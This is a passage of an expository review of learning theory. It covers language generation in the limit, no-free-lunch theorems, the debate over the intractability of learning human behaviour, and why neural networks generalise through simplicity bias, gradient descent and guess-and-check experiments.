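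Mark Gold studied this problem in 1967. In his model, a language is a set of strings, and the learner has a list of candidate languages, which may be infinite. An adversary secretly picks one and shows its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each string, the learner names a language from the list. It succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is always correct.

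Gold proved that no learner can eventually identify every language from valid examples alone, even among the fairly simple languages that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with evenly spaced sequences of whole numbers, some infinite in one direction and some in both.

The adversary shows 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "every whole number from 0 up". It then shows −1 and carries on upwards until the learner guesses "from −1 up", then shows −2, and so on. If the learner ever stops making these guesses, the adversary keeps counting upwards, and the learner never names the right sequence. If the learner keeps making them, the adversary eventually shows every whole number, including the negative ones, and the learner has been wrong infinitely often.

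Kleinberg and Mullainathan require the learner to produce a string from the language that the adversary has not shown yet, rather than name the language. For the number sequences this is easy, and the learner can do it without identifying the true sequence. After seeing 3 and 7, it can produce 11, then 15, then 19, because every sequence on the list that contains 3 and 7 also contains the other three.

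"Language Generation in the Limit" proves that a learner shown examples from an unknown language can, from some point on, produce only valid sentences it has not been shown. This holds whenever the unknown language belongs to a countable collection of infinite languages, meaning one whose members can be put in a numbered list.

Going down the list and dropping each language when a string contradicts it does not work. If a language that is too large comes before the true one, no string from the true language will ever contradict it, and the learner may go on producing invalid strings for ever. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method avoids this. At step t, the learner:

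1. takes the first t languages on the list and drops any that lack a string the adversary has shown;
2. keeps each remaining language only if it lies entirely inside every remaining language that comes before it;
3. produces an unseen string from the last language it has kept.

If a language comes before the true one and does not contain all of it, the adversary must eventually show a string that the earlier language lacks. Once this has happened for all such languages, the true language always passes the second step. Every language that the learner keeps after the true one must lie inside it, so the last one kept contains only valid strings.

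Nobody tells this learner whether a string it produced was valid. It still stops making errors after finitely many, without learning that any particular one was an error. This contradicts the claim that a learner must give a wrong answer to find out that it is wrong.

The guarantee is weaker than a mistake bound in that it sets no limit in advance on the number of errors, and the learner cannot tell when it has made the last one. However, Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a fixed number of different examples is enough when the collection of candidate languages is finite. Their method also needs a list of the candidates and a way to check whether a string belongs to a given one, and a neural network has neither. The theorem therefore shows that the task is possible, but not that language models solve it this way. A string only has to belong to the chosen language to count as valid, so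 a grammatical but false sentence can be valid.

### The price in breadth

The learner stays safe by moving to smaller and smaller languages, so it may end up using only a small part of the true one. If the true language is the positive whole numbers, a learner that produces only powers of 10 meets the requirement. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this to mode collapse, in which a generative model keeps producing a narrow range of outputs. They asked whether a learner must give up breadth to get validity.

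The answer depends on how much of the language the learner must cover. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) shows that, for a large family of language models, a model cannot in general produce only valid strings and still cover the whole language. Later papers studied what share of the language a learner can cover. To measure this, they list the strings of the true language in a fixed order, for example by importance, and count how many of the first n the learner produces before the adversary shows them. The lower density is, roughly, the lowest share that keeps recurring as n grows.

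Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) recount the progress on this measure in *Dense Language Generation Made Simple*. On some collections, the original method has a lower density of zero. Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei found a method that guarantees a lower density of 1/8, and later one that guarantees 1/2. No deterministic method can do better, even if it knows the true language from the start, because the adversary can always show the first string that neither side has produced yet, and so take half of the strings in every early stretch of the language.

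Cai and colleagues reach 1/2 with a simpler method. They trace the original method's weakness to the strings that contradict its current guess, since the learner cannot have produced those strings first. If the learner considers new languages too quickly, contradicting strings can make up nearly all of an early stretch. The simpler method considers more languages only after its guess has gone uncontradicted for an exponentially long time. The number of contradicting strings among the first n then grows only with the logarithm of n, so their share approaches zero.

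They also show that a learner that makes random choices can cover 1 − 1/e of the language, or about 63%, if the adversary must fix the order of its strings in advance. This is the largest share possible in that setting. Both guarantees can hold for several orderings at once, which is useful when people disagree about which strings matter most.

A learner that covers half of every long initial stretch can still leave gaps, and these can keep growing if they are rare. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) finds that the conflict between validity and breadth returns when the learner must also cover each local region. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, work out the best local coverage possible for each language in a countable collection. When the strings lie in a space of more than one dimension, a learner may be unable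 to achieve the best coverage for every language, because achieving it for one can force worse coverage if the true language is another.

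## Why examples alone do not settle unseen cases

Mistake bounds and compression bounds both depend on either a limited class of rules or a preference for some rules over others, and the examples don't supply these. If a learner has neither, each error it makes rules out only that error.

### Six rows out of eight

Suppose an office accepts or rejects forms with three tick-boxes. There are eight ways to fill in the form and 2^8 = 256 possible rules. A learner has seen the office's answer to six of the eight.

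| Boxes with a tick | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| 1 only | No |
| 2 only | No |
| 3 only | No |
| 1 and 3 | Yes |
| 2 and 3 | Yes |
| 1 and 2 | Not seen |
| All three | Not seen |

Four of the 256 rules agree with all six answers.

| The office accepts a form if ticks appear in | Boxes 1 and 2 | All three |
|---|---|---|
| at least two boxes | Yes | Yes |
| exactly two boxes | Yes | No |
| box 3 and at least one other | No | Yes |
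| box 3 and exactly one other | No | No |

For each unseen form, two of the four rules give "yes" and two give "no", so a majority vote is a tie. Learning the correct answer for one unseen form doesn't settle the other. If the office accepts the form with ticks in boxes 1 and 2, only the first two rules still fit, and they give different answers for the form with three ticks.

The same tie occurs with any number of boxes. If a rule fits the examples, reversing its answer on one unseen form gives another possible rule that fits them equally well. The remaining rules therefore come in pairs that disagree about that form. With 20 boxes, a learner that has seen 1,048,575 of the 1,048,576 forms still has two rules left, one for each answer to the last form.

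The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learner therefore needs an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer one rule over another when both fit the examples. Without one, it has no basis for answering unseen cases and must see every case to be sure of getting them all right. If the office had decided each answer by tossing a coin, any learner working through the 20-box forms would get about 524,288 of them wrong. That is only half of the possible errors, but each coin toss is independent, so making one error would not help the learner avoid another.

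Examples can settle unseen cases when combined with an assumption about the rule. If only the number of ticks matters, the office must accept the form with ticks in boxes 1 and 2, because it accepted other forms with two ticks. If the rule also accepts every form with at least a certain number of ticks, a rejected form with one tick and an accepted form with two are enough to settle all eight rows.

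A wrong assumption can be worse than none. Suppose a learner assumes that the rule only requires certain boxes to be ticked and certain others to be empty. No rule of that kind fits the six answers, so the examples reveal the mistake. But they cannot show whether the number of ticks is all that matters, because the office may require box 3 to be ticked.

Inferring unseen cases from examples is a small version of the problem of induction, which the philosopher David Hume discussed in 1748. Past patterns are a reason to expect the same in future only if the future resembles the past, and it would be circular to use past experience to argue that it does.

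### The no-free-lunch theorem

In 1996 David Wolpert proved a general version of the tie, known as a no-free-lunch theorem. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) states that for yes-or-no problems, every learner is right on 50% of unseen examples when averaged over all possible problems.

The average gives every possible labelling of the inputs the same weight. In the three-box case, a learner that answers "yes" to both unseen forms gets both right under one of the four rules, one right under two, and neither right under the last. It averages one right out of two, and so does any other pair of answers, so by this measure a large neural network would do no better than a program that always answers "no".

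Giving every labelling equal weight is the same as labelling each input by a separate coin toss. The labels a learner has seen then carry no information about the rest, so the theorem's assumption already rules out learning.

A textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David proves a different version that does not use an average. For every learner, there is some task on which it will probably do badly, although another learner would do perfectly. No learner can therefore succeed at every task, but the task on which a given learner fails may be one that nobody ever needs to solve.

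### Real problems are not drawn evenly

Goldblum and colleagues accept Wolpert's theorem but deny that real problems are typical of those it averages over. They use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program in a fixed programming language that produces a given output. The full list of answers for the 20-box form has 1,048,576 bits, but a very short program can produce it using the rule "accept if at least ten boxes have a tick".

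Rules like this are extremely rare, because there are far fewer short programs than long lists. Fewer than one list in 10^29 can be compressed by 100 bits or more. Wolpert's average is therefore almost entirely over rules that can't be described much more briefly than by listing all their answers.

Goldblum and colleagues use this to prove a no-free-lunch theorem of their own. A model that predicts labels better than chance also provides a shorter way to write them down, since one can store the model and then only the information needed to correct its predictions. Random labels almost never have a much shorter description, so any saving has to be paid for in the size of the model. For n random labels with C possible values, the following holds for every model p at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

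average loss of p ≥ ln C − (ln 2 / n) × [K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log(1/δ) + c]

Here ln C is the loss from guessing evenly, K(p) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the model, and c is a small constant that depends on the programming language. Suppose the data are a million random yes-or-no labels and the model can be described in 10,000 bits. Guessing evenly gives a loss of 0.693, and if we ignore c, the model's loss on these labels is at least 0.686, so it can hardly fit even the data it was trained on.

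Labels in real datasets can often be compressed. Goldblum and colleagues trained networks on tables of data and on two collections of small photographs, then compressed the networks and used them to encode the labels. They counted the bits for the compressed network, the decompression program and the extra information needed to recover the labels. For most of the tables and both photograph collections, the total was well below the size of a plain list of the labels. Labels chosen uniformly at random could almost never be compressed this much.

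People also cite the no-free-lunch theorems to argue that each kind of problem needs its own specialised learner. To test this, Goldblum and colleagues took tables about subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, turned each row into a picture with one pixel per column, and trained convolutional networks on the pictures. Such networks are designed for photographs, in which nearby pixels tend to be related. The pictures made from tables had no such structure, but the networks still generalised well.

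Wilson also cites the field's history as evidence against the argument for special designs. Researchers once designed image features by hand, then used different kinds of network for images, text and tables, and now use one design, the transformer, for nearly everything.

A developer can also use data to choose the learner. Suppose the developer tests 100 million models on 20,000 examples kept out of training and picks the best. Goldblum and colleagues calculate, with more than 99% confidence, that the chosen model's error rate on new cases from the same source will be within 3.4 percentage points of its test error rate.

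An inductive bias can also favour some rules without excluding the others. Wilson calls this a soft bias, as distinct from a hard restriction. One example is fitting a curve with powers of x up to x^15, with a penalty that increases with the power, so that the learner uses high powers only when the data require them. Wilson tested this method on three problems with different amounts of data, and in every case it did at least as well as both a plain quadratic curve and an unpenalised curve of order 15. Similarly, a learner with a soft preference for "at least two ticks" could still switch to "exactly two" after the office rejected a form with three.

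The evidence that real data are compressible does not solve Hume's problem, because it comes from data that people have already collected. But anyone who concludes from Wolpert's theorem that networks cannot generalise would have to show that real labels are as random as coin tosses, and the labels that Goldblum and colleagues measured are not. Those measurements do not show whether networks favour the right compressible rules.

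Compressibility alone is also not enough. A short program can scramble its input so thoroughly that the output looks random to anyone who does not know the program. A simple rule would then exist, but the learner might not be able to find it in any reasonable time.

### A claimed proof about human behaviour

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue that no method can, with a realistic amount of computing time and data, use examples of human behaviour to produce a program that behaves like a human. They accept that human thought is a form of computation, so such a program is possible in principle.

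Their formal problem is called AI-by-Learning. An engineer can draw as many examples as desired from a source of situations, each paired with something a human might do in it. The examples contain no errors, and the engineer may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program of at most a given size K that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

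where A(s) is the program's behaviour in situation s, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours that a human might show in that situation. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the chance that a random behaviour looks human. The number n is the length of the description of a situation, in bits.

The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. For example, if situations take 100 bits to describe and only one of two possible behaviours is human-like, then with a margin of 1/n² the program has to be right only 50.01% of the time. The method may also fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success doesn't shrink too fast.

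Van Rooij and colleagues prove that even this is intractable, meaning that the resources needed grow so fast with the size of the problem that no method is practical except for small cases. The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Its examples are strings of n bits, each with a one-bit answer, and the solver knows that one of two statements is true:

- Some efficient program of at most a given size k gives the right answer every time.
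- No program of that size does more than negligibly better than guessing.

The solver has to decide which of the two cases holds using only examples, and a perfect program could be any of an enormous number of candidates. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this problem is intractable.

The proof shows that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the one-bit answers as behaviours, and set K equal to k.
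2. Run the supposed learning method on the examples several times.
3. Test each program it produces on fresh examples and keep the best one.
4. If that program clearly beats guessing, conclude that a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, conclude that none does.

If a perfect program exists, the learning method will probably find one that beats chance. If no program of the allowed size can beat chance, the method cannot find one. The procedure would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. This contradicts Hirahara's result, so no fast method for AI-by-Learning can exist.

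Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that AI systems built in the near future will be "decoys", which may look human in casual tests but will be wrong in exponentially many situations. They apply the result to single abilities such as language and reasoning as well as to human thought as a whole. They argue that building the abilities separately would not help, because a practical way to build and combine them would also be a practical way to solve the whole problem.

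### What the proof assumes about human data

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) raises the main objection to the proof by van Rooij and colleagues. They introduce AI-by-Learning with examples from human behaviour, but their proof takes the examples from whatever source the Perfect-vs-Chance problem uses. A method could work well on human behaviour and fail on those other sources, so its success would not imply a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance.

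The proof works if AI-by-Learning requires a method that succeeds on every distribution that a computer can sample quickly. Guerzhoy notes that the appendix to the original paper includes this requirement, that the method learn "regardless of the distribution". But then the theorem shows only that some efficiently computable rules are too hard to learn from examples, which researchers have known since the 1980s.

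Guerzhoy also shows that the argument would rule out learning tasks that are known to be learnable. The mathematics does not depend on the examples being about humans, so replacing human behaviour with the photographs and labels of ImageNet would lead to the conclusion that no practical method can learn to classify them. Neural networks have done this successfully since 2012. The same reasoning would imply that it is intractable to learn whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale, which is plainly easy.

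A class of problems can be intractable even though many of its members are easy. To show that human behaviour is among the hard cases, van Rooij and colleagues would need a mathematical description of that behaviour, and they don't give one. What we know about human behaviour suggests that it has a lot of structure. Human chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess, which excludes most conceivable processes that could generate moves.

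Van Rooij and colleagues say their result is a lower limit on the difficulty of the real task, since a real engineer has worse data than their imaginary one. Guerzhoy replies that their version, though easier in that respect, may be harder in another because it includes sources unlike anything humans produce.

Inductive bias also affects how a network handles unseen cases. Convolutional networks learn to recognise photographs partly because their design suits photographs, and some other design might suit human behaviour. Neerlandistiek (2024), reporting on a talk by van Rooij, describes the theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Guerzhoy thinks any repaired proof would probably have to deal with inductive bias, but doesn't count its neglect as an error in the proof itself.

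One possible repair is to argue that if people can carry out any algorithm, some human behaviour must follow rules that are too hard to learn. Guerzhoy doubts that this is enough. People have limited memory and usually need pen and paper for long calculations. If the data include their written steps, learning may become much easier. If the data leave out something essential, such as the secret key to a cipher, learning is impossible, but only because of how someone chose the data. A repair would have to identify human behaviour that is both unlearnable and interesting.

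The low standard in the definition creates another difficulty for van Rooij and colleagues. Suppose the situation is the beginning of an English text and the behaviour is a next word that a person might have written. A program that always answers "the" would succeed more often than one that picks words at random from the dictionary, however long the text was. Choosing the next word is only a small part of human behaviour, but the example shows that structured data can make the standard very easy to meet.

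Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) added an argument from evolution. A physical process on Earth produced creatures that use language. If no practical process could do this, then either an exponentially unlikely event took place, or computer scientists are wrong about which problems are intractable. This argument is weaker than the objection to the proof. Evolution did not have to learn human behaviour from examples of it, so the task could be feasible for evolution and still be intractable for an engineer who has only the examples.

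Van Rooij and Guest repeated their claim in a 2026 paper for psychologists. They treat the 2024 theorem as established and do not answer Guerzhoy's objection. In Radboud University's press release about the paper, *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij says that AI systems can never be trained well enough to reach human-level cognition, or even get close, whatever resources companies use.

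According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has stressed that the proof allows only sources that a computer can sample quickly, not completely arbitrary ones. These still include sources whose answers come from cryptographic scrambling, and nobody has shown that human behaviour is comparable to such sources.

The dispute is therefore about whether a method for learning human behaviour must also work on every other source that a computer can sample quickly. If it need not, the theorem does not show that human behaviour is too hard to learn. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that it is learnable, so human behaviour could still be one of the hard cases.

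## Why networks tend to find solutions that generalise

Labels in real datasets are often compressible, so a network that tends to learn compressible rules should do well on new cases. Researchers disagree about where this tendency comes from. It could come from the network's design, if most of the weight settings that fit the training data compute simple rules. It could also come from gradient descent, if it finds better settings than a random choice among those that fit.

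If a network's design is enough to make it generalise, then randomly guessing weights until they fit the training data would usually produce a rule that also works on new data, given enough time.

### Many weight settings, one rule

Suppose a form has two tick-boxes, and a network with a single unit accepts the form if the weights on the ticked boxes, plus a constant, add up to more than zero. If random weights produced all 16 possible rules equally often, each would come up 6.25% of the time.

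When the two weights and the constant are random numbers between −1 and 1, the rules "accept every form" and "reject every form" each come up 27.1% of the time. "Accept only forms with both ticks" comes up 2.1% of the time. "Accept forms with exactly one tick" never comes up, because a single unit can't compute it.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured the effect in a network that can compute almost any yes-or-no rule for a form with seven boxes. Each box can be ticked or left blank, so there are 128 ways to fill in the form and 2^128 possible rules, or about 3 × 10^38. They drew the weights at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each rule appeared. If all rules had been equally likely, probably none would have appeared twice. Instead, the counts closely followed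 a formula in which a rule's probability is inversely proportional to its rank, so the most common rule has a probability of about 1.1% and the tenth most common about 0.11%. The formula implies that the most common rule is about 10^38 times as likely as the rarest.

When Valle Pérez and colleagues drew a network's weights at random, all the common rules it produced were simple. This tendency is called simplicity bias. They measured simplicity by writing each rule as a list of 128 answers and checking how far a standard compression method could shorten it. Drawing the weights from a different distribution hardly changed the result.

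One source of the bias is that a simple rule can leave much of a network unused. If the next layer multiplies a unit's output by zero, the weights feeding that unit can take any values without changing the rule. Far fewer weights can vary in this way when a rule uses every unit.

There is also a general upper limit on how often random weights produce a rule f:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) is the approximate length of the rule's shortest description, and a and b are constants that depend on the network. The formula implies that if some rules are much more likely than others, the likely ones must be simple. It does not prove that any particular network is biased, so the evidence for the bias comes from the counts.

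### What happens when the bias is weaker

A network might have a simplicity bias and yet generalise for some other reason. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) tests this possibility by varying the strength of the bias in ten-layer networks whose units apply an S-shaped function called tanh. The bias weakens when a network's random starting weights are spread more widely.

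In one experiment, networks trained on 64 of the 128 seven-box forms until they got every answer right, and were then tested on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 rules fit any given set of 64 answers. A learner that chose among those rules with equal probability did no better than chance on the unseen forms. Networks with a narrow spread of starting weights did much better when the true rule was simple. Networks with a spread eight times as wide fitted the training forms equally well but made significantly more errors on the unseen ones. When the true rule was very complex, all the learners did badly.

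Mingard and colleagues estimate that even the weaker bias made the simplest rules about 10^25 times as likely as the average rule. This was not enough to offset the growth in the number of rules, which is roughly 2^K for descriptions of K bits. In the narrow-spread networks, the probability of each rule falls at about the same rate, as 2^(−K), so the two effects cancel and random weights produce rules of every complexity about equally often.

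Suppose the probability fell only half as fast, as 2^(−K/2). Rules with 40 more bits would be 2^40 times as numerous but each only 2^20 times less likely. As a group, they would come up about a million times as often as the simpler rules, so a network that fitted the training data would nearly always do so with a complicated rule.

Mingard and colleagues saw the same pattern with pictures. Wider starting weights led to more errors on new pictures from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. This evidence is less direct, because they could not measure the probability of individual rules in networks of that size, and they could not make the bias towards simple rules much stronger than usual. Too strong a bias would also do harm, because the network would struggle to find a complex rule when the task needs one. A separate problem is that the simple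 rule may not be the one the developers intended.

### The preference in gradient descent

A training method can also favour some solutions over others even when nothing in the loss favours them. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) calls this an implicit bias. The best-known example comes from *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017), which studied a one-layer network that sorts inputs into two categories, when some boundary separates the training examples perfectly. There are usually many such boundaries, all with zero training errors.

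With the cross-entropy loss, training continues even after every answer is right. Doubling all the weights leaves the decision boundary in place but makes the network more confident, which lowers the loss further. The loss never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps increasing the weights. Soudry and colleagues proved that the boundary meanwhile moves towards the maximum-margin boundary, which is as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

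This happens because the nearest examples come to dominate the gradient. Once the weights are large, the loss on a correctly classified example is roughly e^(−s × distance), where s is the length of the weight vector and distance is how far the example is from the boundary. If s is 10, the loss is about 0.000045 at distance 1 and about 22,000 times smaller at distance 2. Nearly all of each update therefore moves the boundary away from the closest examples.

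A wide margin is useful because a new example can differ more from the training examples before it ends up on the wrong side of the boundary. But the margin widens very slowly. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) shows that the gap between the margin and its maximum shrinks as 1/log(t) after t steps, so halving the gap that remains after 1,000 steps takes about a million steps. This slow widening may be one reason why it helps to keep training after the training errors have gone, and Soudry and colleagues show that it can help even while validation loss is rising. The final boundary does not depend on the starting weights, or on the learning rate if it is small enough.

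Lyu and Li extended the result in 2020 to a family of many-layer networks in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. According to *Position* (2026), they also observed the margin growing on MNIST and CIFAR after the networks had fitted all the training images. Gradient descent behaves similarly in linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a category. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest weights among the infinitely many that fit the data.

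### Guess and check

To separate the two explanations, researchers search for weights without gradient descent. Guess and check draws all the weights at random and tests the network on the training examples. If any answer is wrong, it draws a completely new set. This is literally trial and error, because a failed draw has no influence on the next one. If the networks it accepts do well on new cases, the cause is their design and the distribution of the random weights.

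The volume hypothesis is that, among all the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more of the weight space than those that don't. If it is true, guess and check should generalise about as well as gradient descent.

Let p be the share of weight space that fits the training data, which is the chance that a single draw succeeds. The expected number of draws, E, includes the first one. With probability 1 − p, that draw fails and the learner is back where it started:

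E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p

If one setting in a million fits, guess and check needs a million draws on average.

A learner that draws random weights until they fit the training examples needs far fewer examples than draws. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) explain why in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*. If p is the share of weight space that fits the examples, a learner that stops after about 1/p draws has tried at most about 1/p different rules, however many the network could represent. It has in effect chosen from a finite class of that size, and the number of examples it needs grows with the logarithm of the class size. It therefore needs on the order of ln(1/p) examples. Adding examples makes p smaller, but p can't fall below the share of weight space that computes the correct rule, because the correct rule always fits. If that rule is simple, its share may be fairly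 large.

Valle Pérez and colleagues use an exact version. Let n be the number of training examples and ε the average error on new cases of the networks that guess and check accepts. If some rule can fit the data perfectly, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/p) + ln(2n/δ)] / (n − 1)

Suppose p is 2^(−100), n is 10,000 and δ is 0.01. The average error of networks that fit the examples is then at most 0.83%. But finding one such network by random draws would take about 10^30 draws, or 40 trillion years at a billion draws per second.

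The guarantee is useful only if random weights fit the data much more often than coin tosses would. If a network with random weights gave answers like coin tosses, it would fit n yes-or-no labels with probability 2^(−n). The first term on the right of the formula would then be about ln 2, which allows an error of 50%.

Valle Pérez and colleagues applied this bound to ordinary training by assuming that SGD is almost equally likely to reach any of the weight settings that fit the training data. Later experiments tested that assumption.

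### Random draws against gradient descent

*Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) showed that a network can fit its training data and still generalise badly. The researchers succeeded in training small networks to fit 11 examples while getting five test examples wrong. Ordinary SGD did not end up at such solutions. They then tried several training methods that use no gradient, including guess and check. With small training sets, the resulting networks were about as accurate on new cases as those trained with SGD. The researchers concluded that the tendency to find solutions that generalise does not depend strongly on the training method.

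Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this result to the starting weights. They repeated the comparison with 16 MNIST pictures of the digits 0 and 7, collecting 2,000 networks that fit them from each method. With the starting weights that Chiang and colleagues used, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on test pictures and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With a standard choice of smaller starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%.

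The original starting weights produced large scores, so as soon as all 16 answers were right, the loss was tiny and the gradient almost vanished. Training then stopped before widening the margin. The size of the weights made no difference to guess and check, because multiplying a whole layer by a constant does not change which answer has the highest score.

These figures show both sources of generalisation. Networks picked at random from those that fit 16 examples were right on about 83% of new pictures, compared with about half for a coin toss. Networks trained with SGD made less than a quarter as many errors as the random ones. Peleg and Hein infer that the best solutions take up only a small share of the weight settings that fit, which contradicts the volume hypothesis for training sets of this size.

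Peleg and Hein also found that making networks wider improved SGD but had little effect on guess and check. Because extra layers made both methods worse, they attribute this harm to the design of the network, though they do not claim that depth is always harmful.

### Width and depth in a simpler problem

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies a problem simple enough for proofs: reconstructing a grid of numbers from measurements that are weighted sums of its entries. In the experiments, the grid had 25 entries and there were only 15 measurements, so infinitely many grids fitted the measurements. The true grid had a simple structure called rank one, in which every row is a multiple of the same row. The network produced its grid by multiplying several layers of weights.

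They proved that as the layers get wider, guess and check becomes no better than drawing one set of weights and ignoring the measurements. In a very wide network, the entries of a randomly drawn grid are almost independent, so matching the measurements gives no information about anything the learner has not measured, just as with labels decided by coin tosses. An earlier theorem guarantees that gradient descent does well in one version of this problem, so in some cases good generalisation provably requires something better than random draws.

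Adding layers has the opposite effect. Multiplying many random layers together usually gives something close to a rank-one grid, the structure to be recovered. Alexander and colleagues proved that the chance of a bad reconstruction falls at least as fast as 1 divided by the number of layers. In experiments, gradient descent generally did well at every width and depth, while guess and check got worse with width and better with depth.

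The benefit of depth depends on the true grid having rank one, and the proof also assumes that the layers multiply with no other function between them. This may explain why depth helped here but not in Peleg and Hein's image networks. Extra layers strengthen a particular bias, and whether that is useful depends on the task.

### Larger training sets

Peleg and Hein could not use large training sets, because the number of draws needed grows too fast with the number of examples. With ten categories and 30 examples, random answers would all be right only once in 10^30 attempts. Pakman and colleagues avoided drawing networks one at a time by using the Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists developed to count a system's possible states at each energy level.

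The weights can only be +1 or −1, and the basic network has 75,958 of them. The algorithm flips a few at a time and records the network's accuracy on training and test pictures. Each visit to a particular combination of accuracies adds to a penalty that makes the algorithm less likely to return there. The size of the penalty needed to even out the visits shows how many weight settings have that combination.

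The table compares the average test accuracy after gradient descent with the most common test accuracy among networks that fit every training example. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing in ten categories.

| Dataset | Training examples | Typical fitting network | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |
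| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Almost any weight setting that fits 600 training examples classifies about three-quarters of new digits correctly, even if it wasn't found by gradient descent. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

Pakman and colleagues emphasise that the gap narrows as the training set grows, falling on MNIST from 30.2 percentage points to 13.5. They think this reconciles Peleg and Hein's result, which used at most 32 examples, with a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues on larger training sets. In many of the models in that study, typical networks that fit the training data did at least as well as networks trained with SGD.

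The ratio of errors does not fall consistently with more examples. On MNIST, the typical fitting network makes 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600, while on Fashion-MNIST the ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4. In one exception to the narrowing gap, a deeper network on MNIST saw it grow from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 examples. The results show that random solutions improve quickly with more data, but they don't show that these solutions would catch up with gradient descent on the full 60,000 pictures or in networks with ordinary weights.

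Training can also erase biases that come from the starting weights. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 from starting weights of 25 different sizes. With plain SGD and a low learning rate, every network fitted at least 99.5% of the training pictures, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 barely changed this range. With Adam, a variant of SGD that adjusts the step size for each weight, the range shrank to 4.3 percentage points. With a well-tuned version of SGD it disappeared, and accuracy was 94.2%. The simplicity bias of random weights therefore cannot fully explain how a trained network behaves, because the outcome also depends on how much of that bias the training method preserves.

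### When a small network fits the data

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved that random fitting networks generalise under a fairly simple condition. A small network, with w units in each of d layers, must be able to reproduce the true rule to within a small tolerance on every possible input. The learner doesn't know this small network. It uses a larger one, with W units in each of D layers, and picks evenly among all the weight settings that fit n training examples. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the share of new cases it gets wrong is at most about

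(w × d × W × D) / n

If the small network has 3 layers of 10 units and the large one has 10 layers of 1,000, the numerator is 300,000, while the large network has about 9 million weights. Because the omitted factors may be large, the formula is more useful for showing how the error shrinks with more data than as a guarantee.

The proof counts the ways the large network can contain the small one. In each layer, w units compute what the small network computes, and the other units can compute anything as long as the weights from them to those w units are close to zero. Only the weights feeding the w units, about w × W × D in total, have to be close to particular values. If each has a 1/q chance of falling in its allowed range, the share of weight space that fits the data is at least about q^(−wWD), so ln(1/p) is at most about wWD × ln q. Dividing by the number of examples gives the error rate.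 The extra factor d comes from ln q, because small inaccuracies in the weights can grow from layer to layer, so deeper networks may need narrower ranges.

*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) had used the same kind of argument for weights that can take only a fixed set of values. Madhow and Wang extended it to continuous weights and to training data with some wrong labels. Allowing for wrong labels weakens the guarantee so much that, in a network 1,000 units wide, one wrong label per thousand examples is enough to make it vacuous.

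The theorem depends heavily on the condition that a small network fits the data. This condition fails for random labels, which have no short description. It is plausible for real tasks, since Goldblum and colleagues compressed trained networks and could still use them to predict most labels. The theorem's guarantee gets weaker as W grows, so it is compatible with the harm from width that Alexander and colleagues found.

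Under stricter conditions, a random fitting network can be right on every possible input. Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025), in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, consider tasks in which each label is an exact number. Roughly speaking, each such label removes one dimension from the set of weight settings that fit. Once only the dimensions of the correct settings are left, almost every setting that fits is correct everywhere. The number of examples needed is at most

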